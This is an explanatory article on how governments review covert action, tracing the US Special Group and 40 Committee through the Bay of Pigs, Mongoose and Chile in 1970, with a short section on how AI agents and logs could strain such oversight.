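# Standing review bodies for covert action and covert government use of AI

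## Covert action and the bodies that review it

Covert action is a government's attempt to influence events abroad while keeping its own role hidden, or at least deniable. Governments have used it to spread propaganda, arm rebels, sabotage factories and bring down other governments. Because the public cannot watch such work, many governments have a standing review body, a permanent committee or office with a set membership and remit that approves, reviews or investigates secret operations. Some of these bodies sit inside the government that orders the operations, some in the legislature, and some apart from both. National security agencies now also use advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of whether such a body could oversee that use too.

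### What counts as covert action

On 18 June 1948 the US National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and military affairs, defined covert action in a directive, NSC 10/2. The council cited the "vicious covert activities" of the Soviet Union and assigned the job of countering them to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which already ran espionage abroad (CIA, 1994). According to the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, the agency had received its first, narrower mandate six months earlier partly because it controlled funds that did not require vouchers, so it could pay for operations with little risk of exposure in Washington.

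Under NSC 10/2, covert operations were activities that the government conducted or sponsored against hostile foreign states or groups, or in support of friendly ones. Outsiders were to see no sign of American responsibility, and the operations had to be planned so that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". Officials came to call this plausible deniability, which means planning an operation so that the government or its leader can credibly disclaim it if it is exposed. The directive listed methods including propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage, demolition, and help for guerrillas and underground resistance movements. It excluded espionage, counter-espionage, armed conflict by recognised military forces, and the deceptions that armies use to cover their own operations.

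Congress defined covert action in law in 1991. *A Matter of Trust* (Warner 2019), an article in the CIA's journal, calls the statute arguably the first anywhere to define the practice openly. The law covers government activity to "influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine 2022) lists exceptions for traditional counterintelligence, diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities, and for activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. The law also forbids covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion or the media inside the United States.

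NSC 10/2 defined covert operations by whether the government could credibly deny its role, while the statute defines covert action by whether the government intended to hide that role. The difference matters for review because an operation the government meant to hide is still covert action under the statute, even if its cover story convinces nobody.

A clandestine operation is one whose existence is hidden, whether or not the government would later acknowledge it. Warner writes that the effects of covert action are visible but its sponsor is not, while a clandestine operation conceals both. When the CIA orchestrated the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953, people in Tehran saw the government fall, but the CIA's role was secret. If a military team secretly watches a site in a hostile country and does its job well, nobody learns of the operation. Espionage, the secret collection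 of information, is usually clandestine too. In the early 1960s, for example, the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky passed missile secrets to British and American intelligence, which wanted the information without Moscow finding out that they had it. Open military force hides neither the action nor its sponsor. The governments that drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991 announced what they were doing.

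The difference between clandestine and covert activity can matter a good deal to the people who carry it out. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reported that some Pentagon officials argued the military should keep to clandestine activity because the government can still acknowledge it if it is exposed, which gives captured personnel some protection under the Geneva Conventions. People on a covert mission might forfeit that protection.

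Some operations are hard to classify as either covert action or military activity. A former deputy director of the CIA has described the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as a covert action carried out under a military chain of command, and President Obama announced it on television the same night. The classification determines which legislators are told of an operation and when, so two operations that look identical to their target can be reported to different committees. As DeVine explains, the president must generally notify the intelligence committees of Congress before a covert action begins, whereas the Department of Defense generally tells the armed services committees about its secret operations after they have started. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the department was labelling clandestine intelligence work "operational preparation of the environment",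 a military category, so freely that the distinction had become "all but meaningless". In 2018 Congress classified clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which puts them outside the covert action rules even if the government never intends to acknowledge them.

### What a review body is for

The most basic job of a review body is to check that an operation fits the rest of the government's policy. NSC 10/2 gave the job of checking covert operations against American foreign and military policy to representatives of the Secretaries of State and Defense. If they and the CIA's director disagreed, the dispute went to the National Security Council. Advice drawn up in the State Department in 1947 had said that the department should consider whether each operation was needed, and "judge each case strictly on its merits", before consenting to it. The department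 did not get that power. When Truman left office, the State Department historians write, only the CIA's director and the president had authority to order, approve, manage or curtail an operation. The other departments gave advice. Prior approval, meaning a required decision before an operation starts, came later with the Special Group, the committee of officials that judged CIA proposals from 1955.

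A review body also keeps departments from working against each other. The 1948 directive required the CIA's director to inform any American agencies an operation would affect, including diplomats and military representatives in the area. Otherwise, an ambassador might promise a foreign government that the United States will stay out of its affairs, unaware that the CIA is arming that government's opponents.

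A standing body also makes it easier to establish responsibility. If a named group decided on a named date, later investigators can find out who knew what, and the members have a reason to ask harder questions at the time. Somebody has to end operations too, because secret programmes acquire staff, budgets and foreign partners who depend on them, and no outside critic is there to ask whether the original purpose still holds. In October 1969 the Nixon administration tried to deal with this by requiring the committee to review each year every operation it had approved. On paper at least, any operation that went 12 months without a review would stop automatically.

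### The record and the denial

Assigning responsibility for a covert action requires a record, and plausible deniability gives everyone involved a reason not to make one. Officials have limited records from the beginning. When Sidney Souers, the National Security Council's executive secretary, circulated NSC 10/2, he suggested that members return their copies to his office for filing.

The Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and examined the doctrine of plausible denial in *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, a chapter of its interim report. The committee accepted that the doctrine began as a way to protect the United States and its operatives from the consequences of disclosure, but found that officials had since stretched it to mask the decisions of the president and his senior staff. Subordinates who wanted their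 superiors to be able to deny an operation did not fully inform them about it, and people spoke in euphemisms. The committee saw a risk that a president might order something sensitive by hint, or might miss an official's hint and never learn what the CIA was doing.

The Special Group and its successor, which reviewed covert action, served as what the Church Committee called "circuit breakers" for presidents, because a decision that stopped at the committee never had to reach the Oval Office. A committee set up to make clear who is responsible for covert action can therefore also shield the president from being held responsible.

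Denial abroad doesn't require denial at home, though, because a government can hide its role from a foreign adversary and still keep a secret signed order. American law has arrived at roughly this arrangement since 1974 with the presidential finding, the president's signed determination that a covert action is needed. The practical objection is that any document can leak or end up before a court, and a leader who fears that will prefer to give the order orally.

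### Three kinds of body

One kind of review body is a committee of officials from several departments, usually foreign affairs, defence and intelligence, chaired by someone from the leader's own office. It normally acts before an operation, so it is the kind best placed to refuse one with little disruption. Its members know the policy and can get the agency's director to meet with them. But they all work for the leader whose operations they are judging, so they are poorly placed to resist the leader's instructions or to report them afterwards.

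A legislative committee does not depend on the executive for its position. Before 1974 the US Congress mostly left the agencies alone, and DeVine quotes a description of this as "benign neglect". When the CIA intervened in Iran in 1953, no law required the president to tell Congress anything. The Senate set up its permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. These committees usually learn of an operation after the decision has been made, even when they are told before it begins. A 1980 law required the executive to keep them "fully and currently informed" but stated that this did not mean it needed their approval. The law also let the president, in extraordinary circumstances, limit advance notice to the Gang of Eight, the leaders of the two chambers and of their intelligence committees. Legislators can still use their control of funding and press their objections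 in private.

Some countries add an independent commissioner or expert agency, often led by a judge or former judge, with a professional staff who can read files. Such an office mostly reviews operations that are under way or finished, though a law may also require its consent before particular steps. Its independence matters because the government itself may be the wrongdoer. A United Nations report on counter-terrorism warned that when intelligence agencies break the law, officials may have condoned the conduct "or even secretly directed" it, in which case a committee of those same officials could not provide an effective check. A compilation of good practice by the United Nations (2010) calls for a mixture of bodies, including at least one civilian body that answers to neither the agencies nor the government of the day. The drawback of this independence is usually delay, since an office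 that reviews a coup a year later can establish what happened but cannot reverse it.

### What secrecy does to all of them

All of these bodies work under the same secrecy they are supposed to check. The most direct obstacle is the compartment, which limits a secret to named people, even among those with security clearances. A reviewer with the highest clearance may still be outside the compartment, and reviewers cannot ask about an operation they do not know exists.

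Reviewers also depend on the operating agency for their facts. The agency writes the proposal, estimates the chance of success and later reports the results. According to the State Department, the CIA kept the initiative in the early years of the Special Group partly because members from other departments often could not judge whether a project was feasible. Staff could help, but each additional person who knows a secret might leak it, so agencies can argue for clearing only a few. A senior official or legislator may then have to assess a technical proposal with at most one aide to consult.

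Journalists, political opponents and lawsuits by injured people help expose and correct the mistakes of ordinary government. Covert action prevents most of this by design, because the people it harms are not supposed to know whom to blame. The Congressional Research Service (2019) described congressional oversight as one of the few means by which the American public can have confidence that intelligence work is effective, legal and in line with the country's values. It is also hard to tell whether covert action has worked. If Washington secretly spends money to influence an election abroad and gets the result it wanted, nobody can easily tell how much the money contributed, so a review body can go on approving a method that never worked.

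### Covert use of AI

"Covert government use of AI" can mean two things. A government may use AI to carry out a covert action, for instance by having a model write thousands of messages that appear to come from local people in another country. Or it may hide its use of AI from those meant to oversee it, as an agency would if it ran a model over records on the country's own citizens and never told the legislature. A single programme can do both. But the law on covert action covers only attempts to influence events abroad. An agency that used AI to sift intelligence without telling its overseers would probably fall under the exception for acquiring intelligence, so any duty to disclose the work would have to come from another rule.

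A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. Because the same model can draft a cable, translate an intercepted call, write propaganda or find a flaw in a computer network, a reviewer who knows only that an agency has bought access to it knows little about what the agency does with it.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. Someone might tell an agent to find the journalists in a country who write about a certain mine and win them over. The agent could search the web, compile a list, open accounts and start writing to people. A committee that approved the goal would not have approved each step individually, and might have refused some.

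An AI system's log is the stored record of what the system was told, what it produced and what actions it took. For an agent, this can include every page it opened and every command it ran. Such a log could be a far better record than any Cold War committee had, because it does not depend on an officer's memory or candour. But it may not show who authorised the task, or what happened to a text after somebody copied it out of the system. Whoever runs the computers also decides how long to keep the log and who may read it.

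AI may strain review most by increasing the scale of covert action. Warner argues that covert action has always had to stay small, because an operation that grows too large stops being secret, and that cyberspace has begun to lift this limit by letting states run deniable campaigns cheaply and very widely. He was writing about computer networks in general, but AI systems that can write, translate and act with little supervision will probably loosen the limit further. A committee that reads proposals one at a time has relied on covert action staying small, though people had little reason to notice this while the limit held.

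### Five questions for any review body

A cabinet committee, a panel of legislators and a watchdog agency can look too different to compare. Five questions make it possible:

- Coverage: which operations must come to the body, and who decides whether a given operation falls under the rule? If the operating agency decides, it can avoid review by choosing a different label.
- Information: what can the body see for itself? Reading files and logs directly is a different thing from hearing a briefing by the people who wrote the plan.
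- Independence: who appoints the members, who can remove them, and do they answer to the leader who wants the operation?
- Power to stop: can the body refuse an operation or halt one already under way, or can it only advise and object?
- Follow-up: does the body return to an operation after approving or criticising it, and does anything happen if the agency has ignored its conditions?

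## The US committee that approved CIA operations, 1955 to 1976

From 1955 to 1976, a small committee of American officials decided whether the CIA could carry out its larger covert actions. The committee changed its name twice but kept the same job, and its members came from much the same offices. The government has since declassified many of its minutes, so historians can compare how the committee worked with what its members and the CIA claimed about it.

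### One committee, three names

President Eisenhower created the committee in stages. In March 1954 he approved NSC 5412, a directive that required the CIA's director to consult other departments about covert operations. A revision a year later, NSC 5412/1, made a new Planning Coordination Group the body that normally approved them. Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired that group, soon recommended abolishing it. On 28 December 1955 Eisenhower issued NSC 5412/2, which gave authority to approve operations to "designated representatives" of the president and of the secretaries of State and Defense. These representatives were to meet with the CIA's director. According to the CIA's *Chronology of the 40 Committee*, they formally adopted the name Special Group in March 1959, though officials also called them the 5412 Committee.

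The State Department's member, an official one or two ranks below the secretary, chaired the committee informally until 1961. The deputy secretary of defense represented the Pentagon, and the national security adviser usually represented the president. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, became chairman in 1961, handed the role to General Maxwell Taylor for about a year, and then took it back. Walt Rostow succeeded him under Johnson, and Henry Kissinger held the role under Nixon.

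Every member worked for the president, so the committee was not independent of the person whose policy it was judging. It was only partly independent of the CIA, whose director was a member and helped judge his own agency's proposals. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, the committee's executive assistant until about 1965 was also a CIA officer, who officially worked for the director. Thomas Parrott of the CIA was secretary to the Special Group and two related committees. In the *Testimony of Thomas A Parrott*, he recalled that one of the three produced so much paperwork that he had to get an assistant.

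In 1964 the journalists David Wise and Thomas Ross were about to expose the Special Group in a book, *The Invisible Government*. The CIA reportedly threatened to buy every copy, and the publisher replied that it would just print more (Langbart, 2019, *The Department of State Reacts to Public Revelations of Intelligence Activities, 1964*). On 2 June Bundy (1964) informed the departments in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 303* that the group would now be called the 303 Committee and would keep the same composition, function and responsibility. The new name came from the memorandum's number. After the press named the 303 Committee too, President Nixon's directive NSDM 40 of February 1970 turned it into the 40 Committee and added the Attorney General as a member.

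A reviewer in the CIA's own journal used the book to defend the agency. The reviewer argued that Wise and Ross had undercut their thesis, since the existence of a Special Group suggested that the president's advisers had exactly the control over secret operations that they should have.

### How a proposal moved through the committee

Most proposals began in the CIA, either at a station abroad or in a regional division at headquarters. Ambassadors, the Pentagon, the State Department and presidents also suggested operations. Inside the CIA, the official in charge of clandestine work could approve a cheap, low-risk project himself, while expensive or dangerous ones went to the director. The CIA's 1967 paper *Coordination and Policy Approval of Covert Operations* states that CIA officers cleared every proposal with the ambassador and the responsible assistant secretary of state before the committee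 saw it. *The President's Office*, a chapter of the Church Committee's 1976 final report, describes a looser rule. The CIA's internal directive stated only that officers "should" coordinate with the State Department and would "ordinarily" need the ambassador's agreement. The Church Committee found that departments did not always coordinate even on major proposals.

The CIA's director then decided whether the committee needed to see the proposal. Until 1963 he had no fixed criteria, and a later agency memorandum called the procedure "somewhat cloudy". An instruction of 4 March 1963 listed the kinds of work that generally required approval, such as support for foreign political parties or leaders, economic programmes meant to influence governments, and paramilitary action. According to the State Department, the criteria were risk, chance of success, potential for exposure, political sensitivity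 and cost, and the CIA adopted a threshold of $25,000. The department's historians credit the Special Group with developing these criteria, whereas the CIA described them as its own internal instruction. In either case the director still applied them, so the CIA largely decided which of its proposals the committee reviewed.

The committee reviewed at least one payment below the $25,000 threshold. In July 1972 it approved $20,000 for a foreign president whose name is redacted. He had persuaded Jean-Bedel Bokassa, the dictator of the Central African Republic, not to break relations with Washington over some forged documents, and he wanted to give Bokassa a present.

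Once the director agreed to submit a proposal, the CIA sent the members a memorandum describing its aim, cost, alternatives and risks, and the likely consequences of exposure. The State Department's intelligence bureau drafted comments. The head of the relevant CIA division usually presented the plan in person, and the members could approve, change or reject it. If they disagreed or thought the plan especially sensitive, it went to the president. U. Alexis Johnson, the State Department's member for much of the 1960s, recalled that Bundy consulted the president "to the degree he considered desirable" and did not necessarily tell the others what he had heard. The members normally approved a continuing operation, such as a subsidy to a political party, for a year at most.

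One such subsidy went to political parties in a closely allied country, which the National Security Archive identifies as Italy. In September 1963 the CIA told a board of presidential advisers that it had spent $1 million on the Christian Democrats' campaign in Italy's elections that June, and another $600,000 on other Italian political groups. The 303 Committee considered payments to the ally's parties on 25 June 1965. The minutes describe the operation as a "necessary evil", and Bundy deplored the parties' chronic failure to use "their own bootstraps". In August President Johnson complained about paying "annual dues" to such a prosperous country, then approved the money. When the subsidy came up for renewal in 1966, Peter Jessup, a National Security Council aide, reminded the members of the president's lack of enthusiasm. He wrote that he could find "no fresh reasons" for the payments and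 that the arguments against them had increased.

The Archive interprets Johnson's distaste as an early sign of the project's end. The Church Committee was more critical, and gave Italy as its example of operations that may end only when somebody exposes them. Some programmes lasted 20 to 25 years.

NSDM 40 made the CIA's director responsible for the annual reviews required since October 1969. He sent the committee a status report on each continuing operation. The senators found these reviews were "little more than pro forma exercises", which the director carried out without thorough examination by the committee's members.

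### How much the committee saw

Published figures for the committee's work differ widely, mostly because they count different things. In its 1967 paper, the CIA counted the projects that the committee or its immediate predecessors had approved or reconfirmed: 104 under Eisenhower from March 1955, 163 under Kennedy, and 142 under Johnson up to February 1967. The Church Committee noted that such totals may include new approvals of older projects, so they probably overstate the number of separate operations.

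The senators also calculated that the committee had individually considered about 14 percent of the CIA's several thousand covert action projects since 1961. The rest were supposed to be cheap and low-risk, such as placing an article in a foreign newspaper. The CIA's 1972 *Covert Action Manual* gives a higher figure for the 40 Committee, about one-fourth. The manual's explanation was that the CIA split its work into many small projects. For a propaganda campaign using ten journalists, it might open a project for each one, while the committee would consider the campaign as a whole.

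That defence is reasonable up to a point, but the senators pointed out that small projects can become dangerous. The CIA recruited an agent, code-named QJ/WIN, to find Europeans with criminal connections "for possible multi-purpose use". It later considered him for ZR/RIFLE, its project for a standing ability to carry out assassinations.

The National Security Archive gives a much larger number, reporting that the Special Group approved 550 covert operations between January 1961 and the autumn of 1962. It repeated the figure in a later collection, National Security Archive (2025). It suggests that the official count of 163 must leave out reconnaissance flights, follow-up decisions and proposals below some threshold. This explanation has some support. From 1959 the group also reviewed reconnaissance missions, and its minutes of 28 June 1962, in a record released by the CIA (1962), show it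 giving specific approval to three satellite missions in a single item. Counting every mission as an approval would soon produce a large total.

The number 550 also appears in a CIA memorandum that the Church Committee quoted, but there it counts the covert action projects that existed when the CIA studied the question in 1963. The Special Group had separately approved or reapproved only 86 of them, about 16 percent, between 1 January and 1 December 1962. Because the two accounts share a number and overlap in time, somebody probably mistook a count of existing projects for a count of approvals.

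The pace of work also casts doubt on the figure of 550 approvals. Over about 21 months, it would mean 26 approvals a month from a group that met roughly once a week. The Archive describes 1964 as the peak of activity, yet reports only 23 approvals in the first five months of that year. Its source for the 550 is a book by the historian John Prados, who may have had a separate tally that included reconnaissance. Until someone produces that tally, 163 and 86 are the safer figures.

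### The Bay of Pigs

In March 1960 the Special Group proposed a programme against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba, and Eisenhower approved it. The CIA was to build up a political opposition among Cuban exiles, broadcast propaganda, organise a secret network on the island and train a force outside Cuba for guerrilla warfare. By November the planners had largely given up on small guerrilla teams and were preparing a landing from the sea with air support. CIA officers described the new plan in December to the Special Group, which let the work continue. In April 1961 about 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days.

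The members had endorsed a guerrilla programme and then watched it become an invasion. No written rule at the time specified when a changed operation needed a new decision. The CIA's 1963 instruction added one, at least on paper, which called for resubmission if "developments or changes" warranted re-examining an operation.

Kennedy asked General Taylor to find out what had gone wrong in the Bay of Pigs invasion. Taylor's inquiry concluded that nobody could have hidden American support for an operation of that size, and that officials should have recognised this by about November 1960. It also found that senior officials had directed the operation through ad hoc meetings, without studying written plans or recording what they decided. His report of June 1961 recommended stronger direction of covert operations from the top.

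Kennedy considered reorganising or even dismantling the CIA, according to the National Security Archive (2026), and had his aide Arthur Schlesinger study how Britain ran its intelligence services. Schlesinger blamed the agency's autonomy and proposed that the State Department review and clear its operations.

In the end Kennedy kept the CIA and tightened the committee's procedures. Bundy moved its meetings to the White House and required written papers and more notice of proposals. The next Cuban programme shows the effect. The Special Group considered a first paper on 20 July 1961, and the CIA revised it. According to the source note to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961), the members took up a condensed version on 3 August, made a reduction and sent it on to the president. But in June, two months after the landing, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had argued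 that the group should have some latitude to approve operations without referring each one to the president.

### Mongoose and the plots to kill Castro

In November 1961 Kennedy authorised Operation Mongoose, a campaign of sabotage, propaganda and infiltration to bring down Castro. He apparently found the regular committee too slow or too cautious, so he set up the Special Group (Augmented), which was the same committee plus Taylor as chairman and the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy. Brigadier General Edward Lansdale ran the operation. In February 1962 he proposed overthrowing the Cuban government by October, but acknowledged in the same paper that "we still know too little about the real situation inside Cuba".

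The augmented group restrained Lansdale at first. Alexis Johnson wrote in his memoirs that its members wanted him to concentrate on gathering hard information about possible targets. Robert Kennedy pushed against this restraint, telling colleagues that there was "no excuse for failure". He was a member of the group and the president's brother, so the others probably found him hard to refuse.

Even with close supervision, the group could learn of an operation too late to stop it. In 1962 CIA officers in Miami proposed to contaminate Cuban sugar being shipped to Eastern Europe. The members were unwilling to make ordinary consumers ill, but Johnson recalled that the ship had already left when they learned of the plan.

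The CIA kept its plots to kill Castro even further from the committee. In one of them it worked with American gangsters, and the Church Committee found that CIA officials had decided not to inform the Special Group. The agency also gave a senior case officer the special task of developing an assassination capability, outside the group's review. He answered to the augmented group for his other work, but the formal record does not show that its members knew about the assassination programme.

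What individual members knew is much harder to establish. Johnson insisted that the group never discussed assassinating Castro, but Senate investigators heard conflicting testimony about an August 1962 meeting at which someone apparently raised killing Cuban leaders. Several senior CIA officials testified that such projects fell within general policy that the National Security Council had already approved. The investigators did not find sufficient proof that a president had ordered the plots, and they thought the chain of command was too ambiguous to be certain how high up people knew of them.

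The group's minutes on another target show why written records cannot settle such questions. In August 1960 it discussed how to remove Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister of the Congo. Eisenhower's representative, Gordon Gray, reported that "his associates" felt strongly that "very straightforward action" was necessary. According to the minutes, which the National Security Archive published in its 2025 collection, the group agreed that planning "would not necessarily rule out 'consideration' of any particular kind of activity" that might help to get rid of him. Members could later deny that this wording gave permission to kill Lumumba, even if an officer had read it that way.

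### Could the members judge what they approved?

There is evidence that the committee scrutinised proposals rather than approving them automatically. In its 1967 paper the CIA wrote that members had questioned its presentations, amended them and "on occasion, denied them outright". State Department objections had led the committee to change or reject plans for influencing elections and supporting foreign governments. Alexis Johnson was nicknamed "Dr. No" for turning down so many risky ideas. In 1964 officials told the president's intelligence advisers that the State Department served as the committee's "conscience", and that it had favoured about 23 of 39 proposals so far that year.

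When the group rejected a proposal, its reasons were often diplomatic. Minutes of 15 March 1962 show that it postponed five reconnaissance projects in the Soviet Far East because foreign ministers were meeting in Geneva (CIA 1962). The State Department could make that kind of judgement without the CIA's help.

But the CIA wrote the 1967 account for a government inquiry into its secret funding of private American organisations, and had strong reason to emphasise how closely others controlled the agency. The published text also omits the discussion of proposals the committee rejected, so readers cannot tell whether the committee stopped major operations or only minor ones.

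The committee also sometimes ordered the CIA to act over its director's objections. In April 1963 it told the agency to work with MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, to keep a general strike going against the elected government of Cheddi Jagan in British Guiana. The CIA supplied $435,000, disguised as contributions from American trade unions.

Members from outside the CIA had far more trouble judging whether an operation would work. In 1963, for example, the Special Group agreed to a programme to overthrow the Haitian dictator François Duvalier after a CIA division chief said there was no feasible alternative to working with Juan Bosch, the president of the neighbouring Dominican Republic. At a later meeting the CIA reported that Bosch would not let an exile force use his territory and that the exiles were "of very little use". The members had depended on the CIA for both assessments,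 and the committee had only a small staff of its own to check the first.

Even the CIA's director could not always get his colleagues to consider whether an operation would achieve anything. John McCone, who succeeded Dulles, told the group that a proposed series of sabotage raids on Cuba would do no lasting harm to Castro's economy or armed forces and would "serve no useful purpose". The group reviewed and approved the infiltration missions that were on the same agenda, and sabotage of Cuba continued.

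It was never entirely clear whether the committee could give orders. Alexis Johnson thought it coordinated the departments and that its decisions had no effect until each member carried them out in his own department. Robert Kennedy and the Pentagon tended to treat it as a body that could give orders. Presidents could not easily settle the question, because plausible deniability required them to keep their involvement hidden.

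Follow-up was probably the committee's weakest point. In February 1967, the press revealed that the CIA had been secretly funding the National Student Association. Rostow sent President Johnson the minutes of the committee's discussions of support for youth and student groups, the last of which dated from December 1964. He explained in his covering note that the committee's basic work was "to examine new programs", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. According to Jessup's *Minutes of 303 Action in 1967*, the committee then ordered the CIA to submit every project that might, under the widest interpretation, involve secret support for private voluntary organisations. So the committee could widen its own coverage, but it did so only after the press exposed the funding.

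### Votes by telephone

The Special Group had met weekly from 1959. Under Kissinger the committee met 18 times in 1969, 19 times in 1970 and 17 times in 1971. By the National Security Archive's count, it then met no more than once a year for three years. Couriers carried proposals to the members, who voted by telephone. The Church Committee attributed the drop in meetings partly to there being fewer covert action projects, and found that the members still met over major new ventures. In 1975 they met nine times to discuss Angola.

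Voting by telephone saved officials time, but it removed the discussion that had made the committee useful. When Alexis Johnson objected to a plan at a meeting, the others had to hear his reasons and the CIA had to answer them. A member who voted by telephone might never learn that anyone else had doubts. The 1969 rule on annual reviews also became nearly meaningless, because members renewed old operations by telephone too.

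The committee did not vote on some operations even by telephone, notably the coup that Nixon ordered the CIA to promote in Chile in 1970. It also did not supervise espionage or counterintelligence, although paying a foreign dissident for information can also support his cause. Bundy told Congress in 1975 that the distinction between such work and covert action should be re-examined.

In 1974 Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which required the president himself to approve each covert action. On 18 February 1976 President Ford replaced the 40 Committee with an Operations Advisory Group, whose meetings the secretaries of State and Defense were to attend themselves instead of sending subordinates. The group could no longer approve operations, only advise the president on them. Ford's order required it to discuss each covert action at a formal meeting, with every member or a representative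 present, and to pass any dissents on to the president. The group also had to review existing programmes periodically, but did not have to meet formally to do so.

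## Chile, 1970: an operation kept from the committee

In September and October 1970 the CIA ran two covert operations in Chile to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president. The 40 Committee approved the first. President Nixon ordered the second and told the CIA to keep it from the committee. The few officials who knew about both called them Track I and Track II. The main accounts are two reports by the U.S. Senate's Church Committee, *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975) and its report on assassination plots (November 1975). The CIA later wrote that the Church Committee's work on Chile "still stands as a comprehensive analysis".

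Allende was a socialist senator and self-described Marxist making his fourth run for the presidency. On 4 September he won 36.3 percent of the vote, about 39,000 votes more than the conservative Jorge Alessandri. Because nobody had a majority, the Chilean Congress had to choose between the two men on 24 October. It had always picked the candidate with the most votes, and Washington had seven weeks to keep it from doing so again.

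### Track I: what the committee approved

The committee first discussed the election in April 1969, when the CIA's director, Richard Helms, warned that an operation would fail unless it started early. That December, the embassy and the CIA station in Santiago proposed a campaign against Allende. Two State Department officials questioned whether the United States should get involved, and one said that an Allende victory would not be the same as a Communist victory. The ambassador, Edward Korry, answered that for practical purposes it was the same, and that Allende would be worse than Castro. The sponsors withdrew the proposal because of the department's doubts, but a new version reached the committee in March 1970. Its members then approved four sums of money before the Chilean Congress voted, by the Church Committee's count.

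| Date (1970) | Sum | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | $135,000 | Propaganda and other "spoiling" work against Allende's coalition | Campaign went ahead |
| 27 June | $300,000 | More of the same | Campaign went ahead |
| 14 September | $250,000 | A fund for Korry to influence the vote in Congress | Never spent |
| 14 October | $60,000 | Purchase of a radio station, at Korry's request | Never spent |

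The committee's reports differ on small points. One passage gives the March sum as $125,000, and according to the assassination report, the June decision raised the total to $390,000.

"Spoiling" meant attacking Allende without backing either of his rivals. CIA-funded teams had instructions to paint a slogan that evoked firing squads on 2,000 walls, and posters warned that Allende would end religion and family life. The CIA spent between $800,000 and $1 million on the election, only about half of it on major efforts that the 40 Committee had approved. It also got around the decision not to support a candidate by advising ITT, an American company that owned most of Chile's telephone system, on how to give money to Alessandri. ITT passed about $350,000 to his campaign and party, with much the same result as a CIA subsidy but fewer of the usual controls.

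Alexis Johnson told the committee in March that the State Department was lukewarm about the campaign and would be even less supportive of anything more ambitious. In June Korry asked for more propaganda money and for a $500,000 plan to sway the vote in Congress. When the department hesitated, he asked what Washington would say if people asked what it had done to stop Allende. State Department officials reluctantly voted for the propaganda but spoke against the plan to sway Congress. The committee put that plan off until after the election.

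On 8 September Henry Kissinger, the chairman, asked the embassy for a "cold-blooded assessment" of a military coup. Korry, who had pressed for action against Allende all year, replied four days later that opportunities for further American action with the Chilean military were "nonexistent". The CIA, according to a summary by Kissinger's aide, thought the military was "incapable and unwilling to seize power".

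The committee chose a political scheme instead. Congress would elect Alessandri, who would resign, and the outgoing president, Eduardo Frei, could then legally run in a new election. The only use anyone proposed for the $250,000 was bribing Chilean congressmen. Officials soon saw that this would not work, and Frei refused to interfere. On 29 September the committee turned to economic pressure, hoping to provoke the military to act. It went ahead despite Johnson's objection that economic warfare amounted to a change in foreign policy.

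The State Department's objections therefore delayed Track I and probably kept it smaller, but they did not stop it.

### Track II: the order and who knew of it

On 15 September, the day after the committee settled on the Frei scheme, Nixon met Helms, Kissinger and Attorney General John Mitchell at the White House. Helms's handwritten notes include "One in 10 chance perhaps, but save Chile!" and "no involvement of Embassy". Nixon offered $10 million, more if necessary, and wanted a plan within 48 hours. The next day Helms told his staff that the CIA was to prevent Allende from taking power, and to do so without coordinating with the State or Defense Departments. On 21 September headquarters told the Santiago station that the 40 Committee and the ambassador were also not to know about the operation.

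According to the State Department, Nixon's directive of February 1970 required the CIA's director to get the committee's approval for all major and politically sensitive covert operations. But the requirement rested on the president's authority, so he could waive it by telling the director not to consult the committee.

Kissinger, Mitchell and Helms, three of the 40 Committee's six members, knew about the operation. The Church Committee's staff wrote that only Kissinger knew, but Mitchell and Helms were in the room when Nixon gave the order. The three members who were left out were Johnson, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard, and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They were the only members who spoke for the diplomats and the military.

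Thomas Karamessines, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, suggested two reasons for this when he testified to the senators. One was security, and the other was that there "might be serious objections lodged", particularly by the State Department, if anyone described Track II at a committee meeting.

The CIA also limited dissent among its own staff. It created a special task force with a separate communications channel and excluded most officers who normally worked on Chile. Its officials all testified that they had thought the plan unlikely to succeed, and the head of the task force said the odds never reached "two chances out of 20". The station chief in Santiago repeatedly cabled his doubts, and on 7 October headquarters instructed him to leave "analysis and argumentation" out of his reports.

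### The killing of General Schneider

General René Schneider, the commander of the Chilean army, was the main obstacle to a coup because he insisted that the military respect the constitution. Between 5 and 20 October the CIA contacted senior military and police officers 21 times, mostly through an American military attaché, and assured those willing to act that Washington would support them. It also sent in four agents posing as citizens of other countries. Their main contact was Roberto Viaux, a retired general who had led an army revolt the year before.

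American officials knew early on that the plotters meant to seize Schneider. Chilean officers told the attaché on 7 October that they had studied plans to kidnap him, and the next day headquarters asked the station whether it could do anything to "effect removal of Schneider". On 13 October headquarters authorised $20,000 in cash for Viaux and his associates, along with a promise of $250,000 in life insurance. The station reported the same day that Viaux intended to kidnap the general within 48 hours.

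Two days later Karamessines, Kissinger and Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, agreed that Viaux would fail if he acted alone and that the CIA should warn him off. Viaux's associate replied that the plotters would go ahead regardless. The CIA now favoured a group of serving officers around General Camilo Valenzuela, who commanded the Santiago garrison. That group tried to abduct Schneider on 19 October but missed him because he left a dinner in a private car. They failed again the next day. At about 2 a.m. on 22 October the attaché handed three submachine guns to an officer whom the CIA linked to Valenzuela. Shortly after 8 a.m. a group of men stopped Schneider's car and shot him when he drew his pistol. He died on 25 October, the day after Congress elected Allende by 153 votes to 35.

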